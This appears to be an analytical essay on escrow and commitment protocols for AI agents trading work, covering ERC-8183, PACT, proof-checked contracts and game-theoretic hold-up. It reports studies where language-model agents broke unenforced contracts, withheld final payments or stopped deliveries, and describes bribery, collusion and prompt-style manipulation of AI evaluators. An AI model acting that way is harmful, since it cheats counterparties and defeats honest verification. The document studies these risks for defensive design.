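### ERC-8183, state by state

ERC-8183, by Crapis and colleagues, is a draft standard for paid jobs on Ethereum. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the work is good enough. The client picks the evaluator when it creates the job and can pick itself. The evaluator can also be a smart contract, for example one that checks a mathematical proof.

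Suppose agent A posts the night of processing as a job and agent B is the provider. The job is still worth 110 coins to A and costs B 95, the price is 100, and A loses 3 coins if it locks its money for nothing. The job moves through these states:

1. **Open.** A and B settle the budget. A can cancel.
2. **Funded.** A has locked 100 coins and can't withdraw them. B can submit its work, and the evaluator can reject the job.
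3. **Submitted.** B has posted a reference to its work, such as a hash of the file. Only the evaluator can now approve or reject it.
4. **Completed, rejected or expired.** Approval pays B. Rejection returns the coins to A, and so does a refund after the expiry time.

| State | Who is bound | Who can stall or stop the job | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody | A or B | None beyond fees |
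| Funded, work not started | A | B, by doing nothing until expiry | A: 13 |
| Funded, work under way | A and B | B, by stopping; the evaluator, by rejecting | A: 13; B: rising towards 100 |
| Submitted | B | The evaluator, by rejecting or staying silent | B: 100 |

B gains 5 coins if the evaluator approves and loses 95 if not, so its exposure reaches 100. A's position after submission depends on whether it already has the result. If it does, a rejection leaves A 100 coins better off.

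B posts no deposit, so it has a free option from the time A's job is funded until expiry. If another buyer offers 103 coins, B can drop A's job without losing any money.

Crapis and colleagues argue that the client's inability to withdraw protects the provider once work has started. This is true only if the client isn't also the evaluator. A client that evaluates the work can take the result and reject it, which is hold-up. The protection also ends at expiry, because anyone can then trigger the client's refund, even if finished work is waiting for a decision. The client therefore benefits if the evaluator doesn't decide in time. The evaluator can still approve the work after expiry, but only if nobody has triggered the refund first.

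A client can also attach a hook, an extra contract that runs before and after most steps and can block them. If a hook blocks B's submission until expiry, the money goes back to A. The refund is exempt from hooks so that nobody can block it, but B's payment is not protected this way, so B should read the hook before starting work.

The reference code published with the draft creates two further risks. The specification requires A to state the budget it expects when it pays, which stops B from raising the price at the last moment. The reference code omits this check, so the contract takes whatever budget B has set when A's payment goes through, up to the amount A has authorized. The code also lets an administrator replace the contract and change its fees while jobs are under way, up to the whole payment. Once B had finished the work, a dishonest administrator could demand money from B as easily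 as a dishonest evaluator could.

### An evaluator with a price

Suppose the evaluator earns a fee of 2 coins out of the 100, which the reference code pays only on approval. B now gains 3 coins if the evaluator approves and loses 95 if it doesn't, so B's exposure is 98. The evaluator demands 40 coins from B for its approval.

If the evaluator gains nothing from rejecting the result, carrying out the threat would lose it its fee, so B can ignore the demand. But if A already has the result, A would pay up to 100 coins for a rejection, and the evaluator can collect offers from both sides. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide as it likes and that a rejection is final. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or making it put up a stake.

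A fee paid only on approval also gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. B could submit an empty file and share its 98 coins with the evaluator. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists this kind of bribery and three related attacks. One owner may secretly run both the provider and the evaluator, or fill a pool of evaluators with fake identities. An attacker may also get its own evaluator assigned by jumping ahead of the transaction that makes the assignment. ERC-8183 itself fixes the evaluator when the client creates the job, so this last attack applies to marketplaces that assign evaluators in a separate step.

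In the public discussion of ERC-8183, the draft by Crapis and colleagues, one commenter asked why the client can't release the money itself. Allowing this would improve the design. In the three-key account that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, a satisfied buyer and seller can release the money without the mediator. ERC-8183 still requires the evaluator, which can stall a deal that both sides consider finished.

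Another contributor to that discussion proposed a bond that a failing provider forfeits to the client, and a panel of three reviewers who settle disputes by majority. In a third proposal, evaluators would deposit a stake and be assigned jobs by a weighted random draw, so that the client couldn't choose a friend. The stake has to be large enough that an evaluator would expect to lose more than it gained by cheating. If a bribe could reach 98 coins and the system catches half of all cheats, the stake has to exceed 196 coins, nearly twice the price of the job.

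*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems and standards for agent commerce against two requirements. A system should limit the approval of bad work, and it should let an honest provider get good work accepted within a set time and cost. None of the twelve fully meets either requirement. ERC-8183 and the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a similar system run by Virtuals Protocol, fail the second because neither provides a replacement for an evaluator that refuses to approve work.

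### PACT: a bond for the provider

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, requires the deposit that ERC-8183 leaves out. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Sharma argues that other agent standards identify agents and move their money, but none makes one party pay another when the work is wrong. Both sides sign a PACT contract, which must state what each would owe.

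The buyer puts the price in escrow, the seller posts a bond, and a separate fund pays for checking the work. A facilitator holds all the money and applies fixed rules, but may not judge the work. A verifier tests the result against criteria the parties fixed before the work began. By default, the seller gets the price once the verifier passes the work. The seller gets the bond back later, after a period in which anyone can submit evidence of fraud.

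The bond has to make faking the work unprofitable. Let P be the price, C the cost of doing the work honestly, K the bond, and q the chance that the system catches a fake in time. Let E be any part of the price that the seller receives before the check. An honest seller earns P − C. A cheat earns P if it succeeds, and E − K if it doesn't. Honesty pays when

q(P − E + K) ≥ C.

The facilitator can't see C, but a sensible seller's costs are no higher than its price. Putting P in place of C gives a rule that the facilitator can check:

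K ≥ P(1 − q)/q + E.

In Sharma's example, the price is $180 and the bond is $18. That bond is large enough only if the system catches at least 91% of fakes. If it caught 90%, the bond would have to be $20, and if it caught 50%, $180. Every dollar paid before the check adds a dollar to the required bond. The facilitator must refuse any contract whose bond is smaller than required.

A bond can also discourage a seller from leaving for a better offer, as premiums do in a swap. With a 10-coin bond in the processing deal, B would leave only for a buyer who paid more than 110 coins, rather than 100. If A received the bond, its exposure would fall from 13 coins to 3.

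Whether A receives them depends on one term of the contract, which bases the compensation on either the full price or the money already released. If the seller delivers nothing, the facilitator returns the buyer's money and takes the seller's bond up to the amount set by that term. Read literally, a term based on the money already released takes nothing from a seller that disappears before receiving any. Sharma's sample contract uses that version.

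PACT and ERC-8183 also differ in what happens when the judge stays silent. Under ERC-8183, the client eventually gets a refund. Under PACT's default rules, a delivered job can't move forward until a verifier records a verdict, and the draft sets no deadline for one. If the contract names a verifier, that verifier can keep the buyer's payment and the seller's bond locked indefinitely and demand money from both. The parties can avoid this by not naming a verifier, since any independent verifier can then act. But the facilitator tests independence by comparing identifiers, so it won't detect a seller that runs a verifier under another name.

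### Buying a challenger's silence

An outsider who discovers fraud can report it for a bounty or sell its silence to the seller. If the contract holds back the price until the challenge period ends, a dishonest seller in Sharma's example has $198 to lose, while the bounty has to come out of the $18 bond. Almost any bribe between $18 and $198 would leave both the outsider and the seller better off than a report would.

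Sharma accepts that there is no complete way to stop a seller from paying those who discover its fraud to stay silent. A bounty as large as the seller's loss would leave nothing to compensate the buyer and would encourage false accusations. Under the draft, everyone who independently finds the fraud instead receives the full bounty, so the seller has to pay all of them to stay silent. The buyer can also bring a challenge, and won't stay silent for less than the compensation it would give up. The seller can still pay for silence when only one party has found the fraud.

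Outsiders have even less reason to report fraud after the seller has received the price. The buyer's compensation is paid before the bounty and uses up the whole $18 bond, so the challenger recovers only its costs.

### When the provider hires others

A PACT seller can hire subcontractors under further PACT contracts, up to eight levels deep by default. If a subcontractor fails, its bond compensates the seller that hired it, but the seller still owes its own buyer in full. Without this rule, a seller could pass the job to a shell company, let it fail, and offer the shell's small bond as the only remedy.

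The rule protects the buyer by leaving the seller exposed to its subcontractors. Suppose B takes a $180 job and posts an $18 bond, all of which it would forfeit by failing. B spends $40 on its own part and pays D $60 for a finished part. C is due to receive $60 for the last part, so B expects to gain $20. If C now leaves and B can't replace it, B loses 40 + 60 + 18 = $118. Even if B collects a $6 bond from C, its exposure is

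20 + 118 − 6 = $132.

C would lose its bond and its own profit by leaving, so its threat to leave is credible only if it has a better option. But a $6 bond does little to discourage a demand that could reach $132. Sharma advises sellers to ensure that their subcontractors' liability limits add up to the sellers' own exposure, though a limit gives little protection without a matching bond.

Subcontracts also have to end before the main contract does, and B's own bond stays locked until they end. If the verifier for C's job doesn't report, it could therefore keep B's bond on the main contract locked.

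### Leaving for a set price

PACT treats leaving as a failure and gives a seller no way to announce it early, so a seller that wants to leave lets the deadline pass while the buyer's money is held. An older idea, the leveled commitment contract, sets a penalty for each party and lets either one leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other, which frees both. Sandholm and Lesser proposed these contracts for software agents that negotiate with one another in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), and analysed them further in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001).

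Such a contract doesn't have to list every event that might justify leaving, and nobody has to prove that one occurred. It also saves computing time, because an agent can bid on a rough estimate, work out the details only if it wins, and pay to leave if the job turns out to be bad.

In one of their examples, A needs a job done and B can do it. Each may later get a better offer from somebody else. A's alternative supplier will charge between 0 and 100 coins, and B's alternative customer will pay between 0 and 110, with every price equally likely. A expects to pay 50 elsewhere and B expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

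Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5 coins, and A can leave by paying 30 coins and B by paying 20. B has to decide first, and neither sees the other's outside offer. A will leave if it finds a supplier that charges less than 52.5 − 30 = 22.5 coins, which has a probability of 22.5%.

If B ignored A's choice, it would leave for any offer above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But B also gains if A leaves first, because B can then take its outside offer and collect A's penalty. With an outside offer of b coins, B gets

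- b − 20 if it leaves, and
- 0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 on average if it waits.

Leaving and waiting give B the same expected payoff when b is about 87, so B waits whenever its offer is below that. With an offer of 80, for example, B would get 60 by leaving and about 65 on average by waiting. If B waits, A usually stays too, and B has to do the job for 52.5. If both had to decide at the same time, A would have a similar reason to wait, and the contract could survive even when both would be glad to escape it.

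Even so, the contract helps both parties. A's average cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and B's average income rises from 55 to about 61.7. The penalties also make threats less useful. B can't credibly threaten to leave for an offer below 72.5, and if it leaves, A receives 20 coins. These benefits depend on collecting the penalties, so agents that don't trust each other would have to lock up the penalty money in advance.

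### Payment on proof

ERC-8183 and PACT both rely on somebody's verdict. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) replaces much of that verdict with a mathematical proof. The hired agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which also holds the escrow. The agent can act on the outside world only through the tools that the contract allows, and it must prove that each action keeps to the contract whatever happens next. The Airlock checks each proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

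The parties don't have to understand or trust the agent, because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard. They can check which program the Airlock is running by remote attestation, a report backed by the machine's hardware.

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights of hotels and obtain a visa. The agency can commit the family to at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a separate 300 euros for the agency. If the agency's agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

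| Possible dispute | What happens |
|---|---|
| The family won't approve finished work | The proof releases the money without the family |
| The agency claims its pay too early | The proof fails and the money stays put |
| The family thinks a hotel isn't good enough | A rating method chosen at signing decides, even if it is wrong |
| A recorded booking turns out not to exist | The parties need other evidence, or a remedy agreed in advance |
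| The contract leaves out something important | The agency can still collect its pay |
| The agency stops working | The family waits for the deadline and gets a refund |

The hotel rating is the weak point, because no formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. The parties choose an AI model and a prompt at signing and agree to accept the model's ratings. The agency can't rerun the model until it gets a better rating, because the contract records the first one. But a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model beforehand on borderline and deliberately misleading cases.

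A precise contract can also omit a necessary condition. For example, a contract that required only a flight and a hotel booking would pay out even if their dates didn't match, leaving the buyer with a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using other AI agents to search for such gaps before anyone signs.

Both sides also keep some leverage. The family can't refuse to approve the work, but if the consulate asks for an interview, the family could threaten to miss it unless the agency returns part of its fee. The threat is credible only if the family no longer cares much about the trip. The agency posts no bond in this example, so it can abandon the family for a better customer.

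This design doesn't contradict Goharshady's impossibility theorem, because the theorem covers escrow between two parties with no outside help, and here the Airlock and the rating model provide help. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their main theorems by computer, but they leave to future work whether agents can find the proofs needed for payment quickly and cheaply enough. A contractor that does good work but can't find the proof in time doesn't get paid.

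### What models do with contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write useful contracts for themselves. Two copies of the same model play on a board of sixteen squares. Each tries to cross from one corner to the other, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player has red chips and the other has blue, and each also has two green chips for the corners. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, but nothing if it fails to reach it.

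The players can promise to pay for each other's squares, but without a contract they can break those promises. The six models, which are now old, broke 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- A coded trading contract lists which squares each player will pay for, and a program makes the payments.
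- A plain-language trading contract keeps the negotiation as it is, and another model decides at each move whether the agreement covers it.
- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from one player to the other when somebody reaches the goal.

The models accepted a contract 86% of the time. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded trading contracts, and 46% with plain-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average too few to reach the goal. Players with coded contracts usually went on to trade for the rest, while those with plain-language contracts made and accepted fewer offers, often because they thought the contract had already solved the problem.

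On other boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips. Suppose Blue needs exactly one. Red scores 70 by playing alone and 65 if it gives the chip away, while Blue scores 75 with the chip and nothing without it. Both would be better off if Blue gave Red between 6 and 20 points in return. Yet coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% without significantly raising Red's. About half of the contracts gave both players the same number of squares.

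Points contracts were less even. On boards where Red had the advantage, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player. Blue couldn't finish without Red, so Red could hold out by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When it did, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

Newer models also break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), models carried out an eleven-week catering contract with a simulated partner that kept to the contract as long as they did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything. As the supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games. In one, it stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

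The researchers instructed the models to maximize their own gain. When they also told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell sharply, but so did the models' earnings. An escrow that held the last payment from the start would have stopped the most common breach by customers without relying on the instructions.

None of these experiments tested how models handle extortion in the middle of a deal. Sajja and colleagues allowed no messages or renegotiation after the players had signed, and Wyse and colleagues left renegotiation to later work. The buyers that Yao and colleagues tested engaged in hold-up by offering almost nothing for finished work, but they had no way to threaten further harm. A direct test would lock one agent's money, let a second agent demand more, and vary what the second agent would lose by leaving.

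### How software agents differ

Commitment devices already coordinate trading programs, but Sun, Crapis and colleagues warn that mediators can exploit them. Crapis also co-wrote ERC-8183, whose evaluator has this kind of power.

In principle, agents could also show each other their own code. This helps an agent built to refuse threats, because B can see that a demand would fail, but it hurts one built to take the best offer at each moment, because B can see that it would pay 13 coins to save the deal. B also has to know that the code it reads is the code that is running, which the Airlock's hardware report is meant to confirm. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also notes that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

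Speed makes reputation more valuable. An agent that does hundreds of jobs a day has far more future business to lose by cheating than the laptop seller did, but only if it can't start again under a new name. Fast agents can also use shorter timeouts, so their money is locked up for less time.

Thousands of copies of one model may be buying at the same time. If a seller discovers that the model pays an extra 4 coins under a certain kind of threat, it can make the same threat to every copy. A firm policy of refusal also applies to every copy, so a seller that fails against one learns that the others will refuse too.

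A panel of judges is also less reliable when its members are copies of the same model. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly rejects good work 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly reject good work 2.8% of the time. If all three run the same model and make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Sun, Xiong and colleagues warn about such shared errors, which would weaken the three-reviewer panel proposed for ERC-8183.

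Most agents also have an owner who can overrule them. A spending cap of 100 coins doesn't protect A if B expects the owner to raise it within minutes. The owner can also switch an agent off mid-job, give it new instructions, or sign a side contract without its knowledge. A smart contract removes the owner's control only over the assets it holds. But without that control, an owner who noticed an absurd demand couldn't stop the agent from paying it. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that binding commitments can make threats more credible, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts.

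### How much agents use these systems

Agents already use escrow with evaluators on a large scale, at least by raw job count. RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents, counted 3.23 million jobs on Virtuals' ACP by March 2026. 27,441 wallets had hired an agent, but only 2,091 had provided work. One owner can open many wallets and hire itself, so these figures don't show how many independent parties took part. They also don't show who the evaluators were or how often they rejected work.

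ERC-8183 is still a draft. ValueTheMarkets' *Understanding ERC-8183* reported early versions on the blockchains Base and Abstract and on the test network Arc, but did not give the number of jobs. A related standard, ERC-8004, records agents' identities and reputations. A reader commenting on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* noted that few dealings between agents appeared on the blockchain, and asked whether most were happening elsewhere.

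PACT has a program that checks whether contracts follow its format, but Sharma knows of no buyer, seller or facilitator that exchanges messages using PACT.
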